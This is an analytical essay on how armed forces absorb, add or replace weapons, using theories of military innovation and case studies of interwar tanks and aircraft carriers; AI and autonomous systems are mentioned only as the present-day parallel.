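# Absorption or replacement: how armed forces take in new weapons, from the tank to autonomous systems

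## What counts as absorption and what counts as replacement

Military innovation is the process by which armed forces change how they fight, often after a new weapon appears. Tanks first went into battle in 1916. Aircraft carriers also came out of the First World War, and precision-guided munitions (bombs, shells and missiles that steer themselves or are steered to the target) came out of the Second. Remotely piloted aircraft have been a regular part of American air power since the 1990s. Since 2022 drones, meaning uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land or at sea, have spread through both armies in Ukraine, and Ukraine, Russia and the United States have each begun to build organisations around them. In each of these seven cases, officers and politicians had to settle who would operate the new weapon, what it was for, and what would happen to the units that had done the job before. Armed forces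 now face the same choices about artificial intelligence.

People often say that a new weapon will "replace" an old one, but they use the word for outcomes that have little in common, three of which need separate names.

- Absorption means that existing branches take over a new technology and keep their place, people and main tasks. Between the world wars the French army spread its tanks through the force as support for the infantry, and the infantry stayed the dominant arm.
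- Replacement means that an older arm loses its main task, and then its units and money, to the new technology. In the Second World War carrier aircraft took over the battleship's job of sinking enemy fleets, and the major navies stopped ordering battleships.
- Addition means that a government creates a new branch or command while the older arms stay largely as they were. In February 2024 Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch, as Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko recounts in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), and its infantry and artillery remained.

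Absorption differs from replacement in whether an arm keeps its main task, the one that justifies its size and budget and for which it promotes its officers. An arm that still does that task but with a new tool has absorbed the tool, however much the tool changes daily work. Every arm sheds minor jobs over the years, so losing one does not count as replacement.

### Services, branches, doctrine and force structure

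An armed service is a whole organisation such as an army, a navy or an air force. A branch is a permanent part of a service, such as infantry or armour, with its own training, careers and commanders. (Americans often call the Army or the Navy a "branch" of the military, but here the word means only a part of a service.) A young officer usually joins a branch and spends most of a career in it, so a threat to the branch also threatens the officer's prospects.

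Doctrine is the official account of how forces are meant to fight. Under the American Defense Department's definition, quoted in Suzanne Nielsen's *An Army Transformed* (Strategic Studies Institute, 2010), doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". Force structure is the number and kinds of units a service keeps, for example how many tank battalions, bomber squadrons and ships of each class.

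Doctrine and force structure can change separately. A service can publish a manual full of new ideas and go on paying for the same units, or buy new equipment and leave the manual alone. Nielsen argues that doctrine changes little unless training, personnel policy, organisation and equipment change with it. Force structure is therefore stronger evidence than doctrine, because an older arm loses nothing to a new doctrine until the service disbands one of its battalions.

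### Why the level matters

If a cavalry regiment gives up its horses for armoured cars, the cars have replaced the horses as equipment. But the cavalry as a branch has absorbed the cars, because the regiment keeps its name, its officers and its line in the budget.

The aircraft carrier shows more clearly that the answer depends on the level. At the level of the weapon, aircraft replaced the battleship's guns. Inside the navy, power moved from officers who commanded surface ships towards those who flew. In a summary for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Innovation in Military Organizations*, Harvey Sapolsky, Benjamin Friedman and Brendan Green, who edited *US Military Innovation Since the Cold War* (2009), cite this kind of shift as the usual mark of innovation. The navy as a service lost nothing, because it owned both the carriers and the battleships and kept its mission of controlling the sea. If the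 aircraft had belonged to a separate air force, the same technical change would have been a defeat for the navy.

The levels can also diverge the other way, with people losing their work while the weapon looks unchanged. The political scientist Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that the American MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone flown by a pilot at a distant console, would look the same from outside if an algorithm flew it, because only the software would differ. A count of aircraft would show no change even though the pilots had been replaced.

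Whether a weapon counts as absorbed or as a replacement depends on when the judgment is made as well as on the level. According to Horowitz, the Royal Navy invented the carrier and at first valued it almost entirely for launching aircraft that spotted for battleships. An observer in the 1920s would have been right to call that absorption. By 1945 the right answer was replacement, though no single decision had reversed the earlier one.

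### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each of the seven cases, and the answers at each level decide which outcome a case belongs to.

1. *Who owned the new weapon?* The owner sets the standard by which everyone judges it. Jeckell (2012), in *Drones and Disruptive Innovation*, a guest post by a planning officer with the US Army, traces the design of French tanks to the dominance of the infantry. They were slow, because they had only to keep pace with men on foot, and they carried heavy frontal armour for crossing defended ground. German tanks had thinner armour and weaker guns but better range, speed and communications, and they belonged to new formations that built their methods around those strengths.

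2. *What job did it get first?* New weapons commonly start as helpers to an established arm, like the British carriers that spotted for battleships. The United States and Japan had less invested in the battleship, and their navies came to see the carrier as a striking force in its own right. A helper's job poses no threat to anyone, so the first assignment says a good deal about how the older arms see the newcomer. It does not settle the end of the story.

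3. *What did the older arm lose in tasks, units and money?* These need separate answers because they can come years apart. The historian Edward Katzenbach, whom Fay (2016), in *Military Innovation's Appetite for Destruction*, quotes, wrote in 1958 that the horse cavalry's capacity for survival "borders on the miraculous", given how long it outlived the machine gun, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane. Fay also draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that bureaucracies generally welcome technology that adds to what they have and resist technology that threatens existing practices. Officials who announce a new weapon and cannot name anything they will stop buying are describing absorption or addition.

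4. *Could specialists in the new weapon rise to senior command?* Promotion in the armed services depends on years of proven devotion to a service's established mission, as Nielsen notes from the work of Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow on how large organisations behave. The people who choose the next generals are the ones whom the old system rewarded. It matters, too, what a specialist gets to command. A drone officer who leads only drone units has a career; one who leads a corps or a fleet has influence over everybody else's budget.

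5. *What did combat show?* In peacetime armed forces only prepare for the thing they exist to do, so they have little proof that their present methods work, let alone the alternatives. Caution is reasonable when a wrong guess costs lives. Nielsen gives the example of commanders who had the protection of the heavy M1 Abrams tank in the 1991 Gulf War and might be reluctant to swap it for lighter vehicles and unproven sensors. War supplies the missing evidence, and sometimes the evidence goes against the reformers: Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that some innovations leave a service weaker.

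We treat success in battle as a separate question from success inside the institution, because a weapon can do most of the killing in a war while its operators remain a minor part of another branch.

### What the theories predict

Scholars have offered several explanations of why some new weapons transform a service while others are absorbed into it. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, follows an earlier review by Adam Grissom in sorting the field's main works into four schools, which stress civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. Barry Posen, whom many regard as the field's founder, belongs to the first school, and Stephen Peter Rosen to the third. Other explanations come from research on how weapons spread between states and from business research. Most of these scholars set out to explain "innovation", so working out what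 they predict about absorption, addition and replacement takes some interpretation.

#### Posen: outside pressure and civilian intervention

Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. It set organisation theory, which explains behaviour by the habits and interests of large institutions, against balance-of-power theory, which explains it by threats from other states. Balance-of-power theory proved more useful.

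His argument connects them. Left alone, a military tends to stagnate, because its members have a stake in the existing distribution of power and because any large organisation tries to reduce uncertainty. When civilian leaders begin to fear defeat, they override the resistance, usually with the help of mavericks, officers whose superiors have sidelined their ideas. Britain's integrated air defence system is the standard example, and Sapolsky uses it to sum up the theory in his lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Innovation* (2005).

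If Posen's theory is right, absorption is the normal result when there is little danger. Addition or replacement should follow a rise in danger, and the record should show ministers or presidents forcing the change. A service that reorganised itself around a new weapon without a serious threat or civilian pressure would be evidence against the theory.

#### Rosen: a new theory of victory and a ladder to promotion

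Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1994, first published in 1991) draws mainly on American cases and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about civilians, that they have little influence on major innovation. Rosen argues that change comes from senior officers whose traditional careers have earned them respect. These officers must formulate a new theory of victory, meaning a fundamentally different account of how the service will win the next war. They must then create a path to promotion for younger officers who specialise in the new way of fighting.

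That second step makes the process slow, because junior officers need time to become senior ones. Nielsen lists the peacetime successes that Rosen studied as amphibious warfare (1905 to 1940), carrier aviation (1918 to 1943) and helicopter mobility (1944 to 1965). Rosen held that major innovation comes more easily in peace than in war, and that war tends to produce adjustments to existing methods.

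The prediction is that a weapon whose specialists have no promotion path of their own will stay absorbed into the existing branches, regardless of what ministers order or how well it performs. If they do have one, a new branch can form beside the old ones and displace one of them roughly a generation later.

#### Horowitz: what adoption costs

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, asked why some ways of fighting spread quickly between states and others hardly at all. His adoption-capacity theory is based on the financial intensity of an innovation and the organisational capital needed to adopt it. Financial intensity is the money an innovation requires, which depends partly on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Organisational capital is a military's capacity to absorb change. Innovations require more of it when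 they disrupt what a military sees as its critical task or lower the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

Carrier warfare requires a lot of money and extensive reorganisation, so few states took it up and many invested in submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less reorganisation. Having less old equipment to replace can also be an advantage. Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* explains that the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which outclassed all earlier ones, helped newer naval powers such as Germany gain ground because they had no large old fleet to convert or scrap.

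Horowitz's theory is about states, so it applies only indirectly to branches. It implies that armed forces will quickly absorb a cheap weapon that does not change anyone's status. A weapon that would demote the service's elite is likely to be delayed or limited to a supporting role, especially in old and successful militaries. Younger forces, or those with less invested in the older arm, are more likely to reorganise around it.

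#### Christensen: sustaining and disruptive innovation

Clayton Christensen developed his theory in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) to explain why well-run companies lose their markets. A sustaining innovation improves performance on measures that an organisation already values. Jeckell, who applies the theory to armed forces, counts a method of continuous aiming as sustaining even though it improved the accuracy of naval gunfire by 3,000 percent, because navies already prized accurate gunfire. A disruptive innovation usually performs worse on the accepted measures at first, but it is cheaper, simpler or more convenient. It appeals to users whom the established product serves badly or gives far more than they need.

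Good organisations are quick to exploit sustaining innovations but tend to miss disruptive ones, because their budgets and measures of success favour other work. Disruptive innovations therefore often need a new organisation, or an existing one that values their particular strengths. In armed forces, the established branch absorbs sustaining uses of a new weapon. It neglects disruptive uses, or they develop elsewhere and may later threaten it.

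Jeckell stresses that the same technology can be sustaining or disruptive depending on how a force uses it; the tank was sustaining in France and disruptive in Germany. The classification can predict the outcome only if it is made before the outcome is known. The practical test is whether the new weapon at first looked poor by the older arm's measures.

#### Sapolsky, Friedman and Green: abandoning the old

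In their book, subtitled *Creation Without Destruction*, Sapolsky, Friedman and Green borrow the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which something new has to destroy something old. Fay quotes them as writing that innovation "is the forceful abandonment of the old". Their evidence comes from the United States, which took up stealth aircraft, drones and precision targeting after the Cold War but, they argue, did not significantly change its force structure or its way of fighting.

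They look for the causes in the level of threat, the defence budget, relations between civilians and officers, and politics within and between the services. Sapolsky and Owen Coté had separately argued that competition among services drives innovation, because a service that feels insecure will take risks. The lecture notes at MIT OpenCourseWare give solid-fuelled ballistic missiles on land and at sea as the example. A safe, well-funded service should therefore buy the new weapon and keep the old arm. Replacement should be rare, and should happen when a threat or a rival forces a choice between them.

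These theories overlap, so one case can fit several of them, and the most useful evidence comes from cases where they predict different outcomes. If a president orders the creation of a drone command but nobody changes the promotion rules, the command has a fair chance under Posen's theory and very little under Rosen's. If a specialist branch forms during two years of war, the timing is evidence against Rosen's theory. If a cheap weapon meets years of obstruction, that suggests that, of Horowitz's two factors, status matters more than money. The hardest disagreement is over what counts as innovation. Rosen counts either a major change in how one of a service's main combat arms fights or the creation of a new one, so absorption can qualify if it goes deep enough, and so can addition. Sapolsky, Friedman and Green would count neither until an older arm gave something up.

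## Tanks between infantry, cavalry and a corps of their own, 1916–1945

British crews drove the first tanks into battle on the Somme on 15 September 1916. Over the next 25 years, Britain, France, the United States and Germany all built armoured forces around much the same machine, but they assigned it to different branches of their armies.

| Army | Who owned the tanks | Large tank formations |
|---|---|---|
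| Britain | Tank Corps from 1917 ("Royal" from 1923), merged with the mechanised cavalry as the Royal Armoured Corps in April 1939 | Permanent Tank Brigade from 1933; Mobile Division from 1937, later the 1st Armoured Division |
| France | Infantry, with the cavalry building its own force in the 1930s | Three light mechanised divisions (cavalry) and three armoured divisions (infantry) in May 1940, with a fourth armoured division forming |
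| United States | Infantry from 1920; cavalry too from the early 1930s; Armored Force from July 1940 | Two armoured divisions in July 1940, sixteen by 1943 |
| Germany | A new panzer (armoured) arm in the 1930s | Three panzer divisions in October 1935, ten in May 1940 |

### Two British corps with one root

The first tank crews belonged to the Machine Gun Corps, which the British army had created in 1915. In *How to Transform the Army for Drone Warfare*, the US Army officer Hollenbeck explains that European armies entered the First World War without grasping how hard it was to use machine guns in large numbers. The British had used them in colonial wars all over the world, but a year into the war they still had not worked out how to use them against an enemy of equal strength. The new corps managed the machine gun battalions, improved their tactics and trained experts. Its lessons spread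 through the rest of the army, and the War Office disbanded the corps in 1922.

The army first added the corps and then absorbed its work. Hollenbeck argues that the army no longer needed the corps, but money probably mattered too. According to Kuo, the army shrank from 3.5 million men at the Armistice to 800,000 within a year and 350,000 the year after, and cutting a corps whose work others had learned to do was an easy way to save money.

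Britain's tank crews left the Machine Gun Corps in 1917 to form the Tank Corps, which survived the postwar cuts that ended the Machine Gun Corps. An infantry battalion can look after a few machine guns with some extra training, but tanks needed drivers, mechanics, workshops and spare parts, so it made sense to give them a separate corps. The corps also gave Britain a body of serving officers whose careers depended on the tank, which the French and American armies lacked in the 1920s.

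### Tanks under the older arms in France and the United States

In France the infantry took charge of the tanks after the war. The slow, thickly armoured tanks that Jeckell describes suited only the infantry, as did the position of the Char B's heavy gun. No turret of the time could carry the gun, so it sat in the hull, and the crew had to turn the whole tank to aim it. This was a minor problem against a trench or a bunker but a serious one against other tanks. French designers had not built their vehicles to hit moving targets or to fight while manoeuvring.

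From the mid-1930s the French cavalry formed its own light mechanised divisions, which combined tanks with motorised infantry and artillery, because it needed a mechanical way to do its traditional work of scouting ahead and screening the main army. These divisions were the nearest French equivalent of the panzer division. When Germany attacked in May 1940, France had roughly 3,000 tanks to Germany's 2,500, but a large share of the French tanks were stationed along the front in separate battalions that supported the infantry. The infantry's own armoured divisions were only a few months old.

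France is therefore a clear case of absorption, in the cavalry as well as the infantry, but absorption alone may not explain its defeat. The French high command also misjudged where the main German attack would fall and sent its best mobile reserve to the wrong end of the front.

In the United States, the National Defense Act of 1920 confirmed the cavalry as a separate combat branch and attached the small wartime Tank Corps to the infantry. *From Horses to Tanks* (Hayes, 2025) describes how Adna Chaffee, a cavalryman, worked around this law. Chaffee had never been inside a tank when, as a staff officer in 1928, he helped to organise a demonstration by an experimental mechanised force. It impressed him so much that he proposed spending $4 million over four years on a self-contained mechanised regiment. He later obtained tanks for the cavalry by requisitioning them as "combat cars". Douglas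 MacArthur, the army's Chief of Staff, ordered every combat branch to mechanise, and in 1933 the 1st Cavalry became the first horse unit to do so completely.

The infantry and the cavalry therefore each had a small tank force, and Hollenbeck writes that each developed tanks for its own purposes. Nobody worked on what else tanks might do, because the army recognised no other category of use. Hollenbeck contrasts this with the army's aviators, who gained so much independence that they lost touch with the troops on the ground. Sickler's dissertation on American armour before the Second World War uses the term "martial knowledge" for the beliefs about war that a military community holds as truth, which help shape such arrangements. General John Herr, the chief of cavalry, expressed one such belief in 1939 when he told Congress that horses "had stood the acid test of war".

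In July 1940, a few weeks after France fell, Chief of Staff George Marshall created the Armored Force and put Chaffee in charge. It had fewer than 1,000 light tanks. Three years later, sixteen of the army's roughly ninety divisions were armoured. For the infantry and artillery the new force was an addition, since both kept their tasks and most divisions were still infantry.

The timing fits Posen's theory that fear of defeat breaks the deadlock, although a general rather than a civilian broke it. It fits Rosen's theory less well, because he would have expected the change to take a generation. Tank specialists had no promotion path of their own before 1940, yet the new force grew eightfold in three years. Chaffee, a respected cavalryman, does resemble Rosen's typical reformer.

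### Germany's panzer divisions

The Treaty of Versailles banned German tanks and limited the army to 100,000 men. German officers worked out their methods mostly with dummy tanks, and at a school they ran with the Soviets at Kazan.

Kuo argues that "blitzkrieg" developed from an existing method and was not the revolutionary invention of popular accounts. In 1918 German infantry had learned to infiltrate, slipping past strongpoints and leaving them for others to deal with. Between the wars the army added motor vehicles and radios to this method. The general staff also considered two more radical ideas and dropped both. General Hans von Seeckt wanted a small professional army with mechanised troops that could strike before an enemy had mobilised, but during the Ruhr crisis of 1923 the army concluded that the plan rested on exaggerated estimates. Other officers proposed a guerrilla war against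 invaders, but the idea failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929.

By 1932 the German army had committed itself to using tanks in mechanised forces that combined all arms. A panzer division had its own motorised infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns, and its officers trained to use them together. The infantry went forward with the tanks, cleared the positions the tanks had bypassed and held the captured ground. Anti-tank guns travelled close behind the front, and panzer crews had orders to fall back if enemy tanks appeared and draw them onto the hidden guns.

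These divisions were a small elite. By September 1939 the army had slightly more than its planned 102 divisions, and most of its men still moved on foot, with horses and by rail. Germany had added a new arm beside an infantry that kept its main task. Kuo's chronology puts the decision before Hitler took power in 1933, so no politician forced the tank on reluctant generals, although Hitler did provide the money.

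Jeckell and Kuo classify the same events in opposite ways. Jeckell treats the German tank as the disruptive innovation. Kuo argues that the British were the disruptors, because they meant to do without the older arms, while the Germans fitted tanks into ideas they already had. They disagree because Jeckell looks at the German formations, which were new, and Kuo looks at the German way of fighting, which was largely old. The disagreement is a problem for forecasting with Christensen's categories, since two careful readers apply them differently even when they know the outcome.

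### Britain's bet on the tank alone

Britain had the oldest tank corps of the four, yet its armour did badly against the Germans in North Africa for well over a year. For decades the accepted explanation was that conservative generals had stifled a few far-sighted tank enthusiasts. Captain Basil Liddell Hart, the writer who did most to spread this explanation, was one of the enthusiasts. Kuo argues, first in a 2021 paper and then in "Dangerous Changes" (*International Security*, 2022), that the army's leaders listened to the enthusiasts too much.

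Kuo's theory starts from the gap between what a government asks of a service and the resources it provides. If commitments grow or resources shrink, but not both, the pressure can be healthy, because the service tries out new methods over many years and critics have time to find the faults. If both happen at once, which Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch", officers begin to doubt that their service can do its job or justify its existence. They become receptive to schemes that promise much more for much less, accept weak evidence for them, and hurry. Because money is short, they also fund the new capability by running down the old ones. When war comes, the new capability cannot do everything alone, the enemy exploits its weaknesses, and the service has to relearn what it gave up.

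The British army meets the starting condition very well. After the First World War the empire grew from a fifth of the world's land to a quarter. The army also faced an insurgency in Ireland and a treaty obligation to guarantee the borders between Germany, France and Belgium. In 1919 the cabinet told the services to assume that no great war would come for ten years, and it kept renewing this assumption until 1932. Between the budgets of 1922–23 and 1925–26 the army's funds fell by 25 percent, and almost all the real savings in defence came from the army. When Britain later rearmed, most of the money went to the navy and the air force.

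Among the tank's enthusiasts, Liddell Hart and Colonel J. F. C. Fuller supplied the theory, and George Lindsay, Charles Broad and Percy Hobart of the Royal Tank Corps put it into practice. They expected fast tanks to drive deep into the enemy's rear and wreck its headquarters without the other arms taking part. The tank, Liddell Hart wrote, would "swallow the infantryman, the field artilleryman, the engineer and signaller". Fuller reckoned that one remodelled division would be worth at least four existing ones in a major war. Tanks would also police the colonies and, equipped with non-lethal gas, disperse rioters at home. Carried out in full, this programme would have replaced infantry, artillery and horsed cavalry all at once.

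The British Army's exercises gave little support to the case for independent armoured forces. In 1927 the Experimental Mechanised Force, the first fully mechanised combat brigade in the world, tried to seize some high ground, but an infantry division marched through the night and got there first. In 1928 the same infantry division, with some armour and artillery added, held the force to a stalemate. In 1934 Lindsay led what amounted to an armoured division on a raid, and an infantry division blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's leadership. As a result, Hobart's idea of an independent tank brigade won out over Lindsay's mixed division.

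These were unfair trials of the tank, as Liddell Hart said. The director of the 1928 exercises admitted that he had designed them to bring out the armoured force's limitations. The army was also so short of money that one experimental medium tank could cost more than the annual budget for tank experiments. But the critics' worries came from experience. German guns had destroyed many British tanks in the First World War, and the newer models still broke down constantly. In the mid-1930s, soldiers called the "Mobile Force" of light tanks that the War Office had sent to Egypt the "Mobile Farce" because so many of its tracks broke.

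In 1927 the head of the army, Field Marshal George Milne, told the experimental force that it was working on "absolutely the right lines". The final pre-war design for the armoured division included one infantry battalion, but during the war the army settled on four.

### The Desert War as a test, 1941–1942

Kuo tests the theory in North Africa because the British should have won there. They started almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery than the Germans, and their equipment was of similar quality, except that the Germans had better anti-tank guns. The open desert was ideal for fast tanks, and Hobart had trained British armour there before the war.

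The results were poor for sixteen months. General Erwin Rommel arrived in February 1941 and soon drove the British out of Libya, apart from the besieged port of Tobruk. Two attempts to relieve it, in May and June 1941, failed with heavy tank losses. A third, Operation Crusader, succeeded at the end of the year, but the British lost more tanks than they could accept. In the Battle of Gazala, in May and June 1942, Rommel drove the British Eighth Army back again and took Tobruk.

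British plans assumed that tanks would seek out the panzers and decide the campaign in a tank battle. Rommel instead pushed his anti-tank guns forward, drew the British tanks on to them, and saved his own tanks for attacking supply columns, infantry and headquarters. The remedy, known since 1918, was for infantry to spot the guns and artillery to shell them before the tanks advanced. But in the armoured divisions the infantry and artillery usually stayed in the rear, and neither had a practised method of supporting fast tanks. In Operation Crusader the Eighth Army had many more field guns than its enemy, but the panzer divisions typically had more artillery support where the two sides fought.

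This also harmed the ordinary infantry divisions. Their commanders had learned to regard the tank as the main defence against other tanks, so they insisted on having armour close by, which left the British tanks scattered. Claude Auchinleck, the commander-in-chief, complained of the belief that the Royal Armoured Corps was "an army within an army".

From July 1942 the British went back to older methods, first in defence. At Alam Halfa, around the start of September, tanks and anti-tank gunners hid in the folds of a ridge and waited until the German tanks were within 300 yards. More than 100 field guns then opened fire. General Bernard Montgomery spent nearly two months after that retraining the army for a set-piece attack in the style of 1918. The Second Battle of El Alamein opened on 23 October with a bombardment that destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns, and the infantry advanced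 behind a moving barrage. Montgomery had predicted a battle of 10 to 12 days and told the medical services to expect 13,000 casualties, and the battle lasted 12 days with 13,110 casualties.

### Other explanations of British failure

Neither Rommel's leadership nor German cohesion explains the British improvement, because Rommel commanded for most of the period and the German army was as cohesive in October 1942 as in May. Lack of money cannot be the full explanation either, since the Germans had far less experience with tanks than the British, and by August 1939 British factories were producing more of them each month.

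Better equipment is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Kuo mentions that the British infantry received more anti-tank weapons in 1942, and the American Sherman tank reached the Eighth Army in time for Second Alamein. The return to combined arms (using infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft together so each covers the others' weaknesses) therefore shares the credit with better weapons, and nobody can say in what proportion.

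Kuo also leaves out the winter of 1940–41, when a small British force destroyed an Italian army, on the grounds that the 7th Armoured Division fought only minor skirmishes and the Italians had poor tanks and low morale. This understates the division's role, since part of it cut off the Italian retreat at Beda Fomm in February 1941. But the column that first blocked the road consisted of armoured cars, infantry and guns, and tanks joined it later, so the episode does little to vindicate Hobart. A more serious limit is that only the British case tests Kuo's theory directly. He presents Germany as an example of a healthier process and says the theory does not predict success there.

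Alaric Searle, a historian at the German armed forces' research centre in Potsdam, blames the cavalry instead. His article in Nuova Antologia Militare's *Storia Militare Contemporanea* (2023) centres on Field Marshal Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, who headed the army from 1933 to 1936 and wanted to preserve its traditions. In October 1934 he proposed a Mobile Division combining the Tank Brigade with a brigade of mechanised cavalry. The plan secured a future for the cavalry regiments, which needed something cheap and fast to drive. The army gradually abandoned its medium tank, and in November 1936 the War Office decided that all mechanised cavalry units should become light tank regiments. Britain went to war with too many thinly armoured, under-gunned light tanks. Searle concedes that shortage of money and technical problems were also partly why the army abandoned the medium tank. But even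 J. P. Harris, whose *Men, Ideas and Tanks* (1995) generally defends Montgomery-Massingberd, thought the plans owed too much to a wish to find "congenial employment for cavalry regiments".

Kuo points out, however, that units of the old Royal Tank Corps charged German guns in the desert much as the former cavalry regiments did, so cavalry habits cannot explain the charges. This argument is strong on tactics but weak on equipment. Searle's evidence helps explain why the army had the wrong tanks in 1939, and Kuo's explains why the tanks fought without infantry and guns. Both accounts apply to the Mobile Division, where an all-tank brigade served beside cavalry brigades that also consisted largely of tanks, with little infantry to support either.

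### What became of the horse cavalry

Katzenbach's 1958 study made the horse cavalry the standard example of soldiers clinging to an obsolete weapon. He attributed much of the cavalry's survival to "the emotion-packed matter of prestige". Some later historians object that cavalry was still useful in Palestine in 1917 and 1918 and in the Soviet-Polish War of 1919–20, and that many cavalry officers accepted machines.

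Searle largely sides with Katzenbach. In 1926 a War Office committee asked selected officers what cavalry an expeditionary force would need. It tallied 27 answers on the cavalry division: 17 in favour of keeping it at its existing strength, six in favour of replacing three regiments with armoured cars or machine guns, and four describing the division as unnecessary. In its final report, the committee recommended that each man carry either a sword or a lance as well as a rifle.

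The usual defence of the horse was that machines would one day replace it, but not yet. Much of this was sentiment; officers' memoirs dwell on polo and on hunting in India. There was also a rational case. The committee assumed that a European war was extremely unlikely and that the army would probably fight in poor countries with few roads, and the armoured vehicles that might replace the horse were not yet available.

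The War Office converted the cavalry regiments slowly. It approved the change from horses to armoured cars for two of them in 1927, and most of the others followed in the later 1930s. In September 1938 senior officers agreed to combine the mechanised cavalry and the Royal Tank Corps under the name "Armoured Corps". They thought it did not need the prefix "Royal", since the cavalry regiments would keep their full titles. As late as August 1939 the army decided to guarantee the horses of its cavalry and former cavalry regiments for another three years, although nobody expected to ride them into battle.

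The American cavalry fared worse. In the Louisiana manoeuvres of September 1941, with 470,000 troops and 32,000 horses, the cavalry did well in the first exercise while tanks slid off muddy roads and ran out of fuel. In the second, an armoured force under George Patton encircled the opposing army and forced its surrender three days early. Herr had wanted tanks to serve under the mounted cavalry, but Marshall had already separated the Armored Force from the cavalry, and that force became the army's mobile striking arm. The army mechanised or dismounted its remaining horse units before sending them into combat, and in 1950 it merged what was left of the cavalry with the tank units in a single armour branch.

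Both countries gave up the horse, but the British cavalry regiments survived in tanks and armoured cars and kept their traditional work of scouting, screening and pursuit. The American case is closer to replacement, because a new organisation took over the cavalry's most important task, mobile attack, and left it with reconnaissance. Even so, Chaffee and Patton, who led the new armoured forces, were both cavalrymen.

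Britain had a separate tank corps, but this did not guarantee its officers senior command. When the Mobile Division needed its first commander in 1937, the head of the army, Field Marshal Cyril Deverell, recommended a cavalry general. The war minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, objected for two months until Deverell withdrew the recommendation, but the post still did not go to an advocate of the tank.

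## Aircraft carriers and battleships, 1918–1945

Armies argued over which branch should have the tank, whereas the first question about aircraft at sea was which armed service should have them. Britain answered this differently from the United States and Japan, the other two countries that built more than a few carriers.

In 1918 the battleship dominated all three navies. Their officers expected a great gun battle between two battle lines, the rows of battleships at the core of each fleet, to decide a war at sea. The British and Germans had fought an inconclusive one at Jutland in 1916. Naval guns now outranged the eyesight of the men who aimed them, but an observer in an aircraft could watch the shells land and correct the aim. Aircraft could also find the enemy, and van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, notes that the British felt the lack of air scouting badly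 at Jutland. The first carriers were auxiliaries that scouted and screened for the battle line, according to USNI News' *History's Costliest Fleet Auxiliary* (2013).

The bolder idea, that carrier aircraft could sink the enemy fleet themselves, had little evidence to support it in the 1920s. Naval aircraft could not lift a bomb big enough to sink a battleship. They could carry a torpedo, but to drop it the pilot had to fly low and straight towards the ship's guns, which van Tol calls almost suicidal. The aeroplane was a poor weapon by the standards used to judge battleships, as Christensen's theory predicts for a disruptive innovation at the start.

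### The American bureau and the law on command

In 1919 the General Board, a panel of senior officers who advised the US navy secretary, called aircraft an essential arm of the fleet (Mayer 2019, *Incubate Innovation*). A few years later the same board warned that a navy should not "pin its faith and change its practice upon mere theories" about untried weapons.

Much of the pressure to go further came from outside the navy. Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the Army's air service wanted a single air force to own all military aircraft, and in July 1921 his bombers sank the *Ostfriesland*, a captured German battleship anchored with nobody aboard. That summer Congress gave the navy its own Bureau of Aeronautics. According to Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011) in *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*, the bureau set the requirements and drew up the budget for new aircraft, ran a government aircraft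 factory in Philadelphia, trained the navy's aviators and had some control over their promotion. They also call the bureau the main obstacle to putting all American military aviation into one department.

Rear Admiral William Moffett ran the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933. He cultivated members of Congress, got prominent people to lobby the president and supported a popular film about naval flyers, *Hell Divers* (1931). Because the bureau had its own money, work on small items such as engine starters and arresting gear (the wires that stop a landing aircraft) did not have to compete with battleships for funds every year.

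In 1926 Congress required that the captains of aircraft carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations be aviators. Most officers fly for only a few years, so a young officer who chose flying in 1920 risked having no senior post to move into at forty. The law reserved some of these posts for aviators, though van Tol notes that there were still more pilots than posts. It also drew ambitious officers from other parts of the navy into aviation. Ernest King learned to fly at 48 and William Halsey at 52, and both later commanded carriers and then fleets.

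The bureau and the law gave aviators the promotion path that Rosen's theory requires, and they reached the top of the navy about a generation later, as he would predict. But Congress created both, which counts against his claim that civilians have little influence on major innovation. Mitchell's campaign also gave the navy a strong reason to take aviation seriously before losing control of it, so the rivalry between services that Sapolsky and Coté stress is also part of the explanation.

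### Why the size of one strike mattered

In the early 1920s the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, ran war games using performance figures from the Bureau of Aeronautics. The college's president, Admiral William Sims, insisted that the rules follow real data. By 1923 the results were influencing the design of warships and of the navy's large annual exercises, the "fleet problems", and lessons from the exercises in turn shaped the rules of the games.

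The games showed that a carrier fights differently from a battleship. A battleship fires continuously, so two battle lines wear each other down over an hour or more, and a damaged ship can usually keep firing with the turrets it has left. A carrier delivers its striking power all at once, in what the Newport players called a pulse, and cannot strike again until its aircraft have landed, refuelled and rearmed.

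As a made-up example, suppose a carrier can send 36 aircraft against an enemy carrier, the enemy's fighters and guns can stop 12 attackers in each raid, and one in eight of the rest scores a hit.

- If all 36 arrive together, 24 get past the defences and score three hits.
- If they arrive in three groups of 12, an hour apart, the defenders stop every group and the carrier takes no hits.
- If 72 arrive together, 60 get past the defences and score seven or eight hits, so twice the aircraft do two and a half times the damage.

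If three hits are enough to wreck a flight deck, the first full raid also stops the 36 aircraft the other side was about to send. The side that finds the enemy and launches first can therefore win before the enemy has attacked.

Hone and colleagues explain that in 1935 and 1936 no navy knew how to protect a carrier from a well-executed raid, because fighters were hardly faster than the bombers they had to catch, and every fighter on board took the place of an attack aircraft. Under American doctrine, carriers were therefore to gain control of the air by destroying the enemy's carriers.

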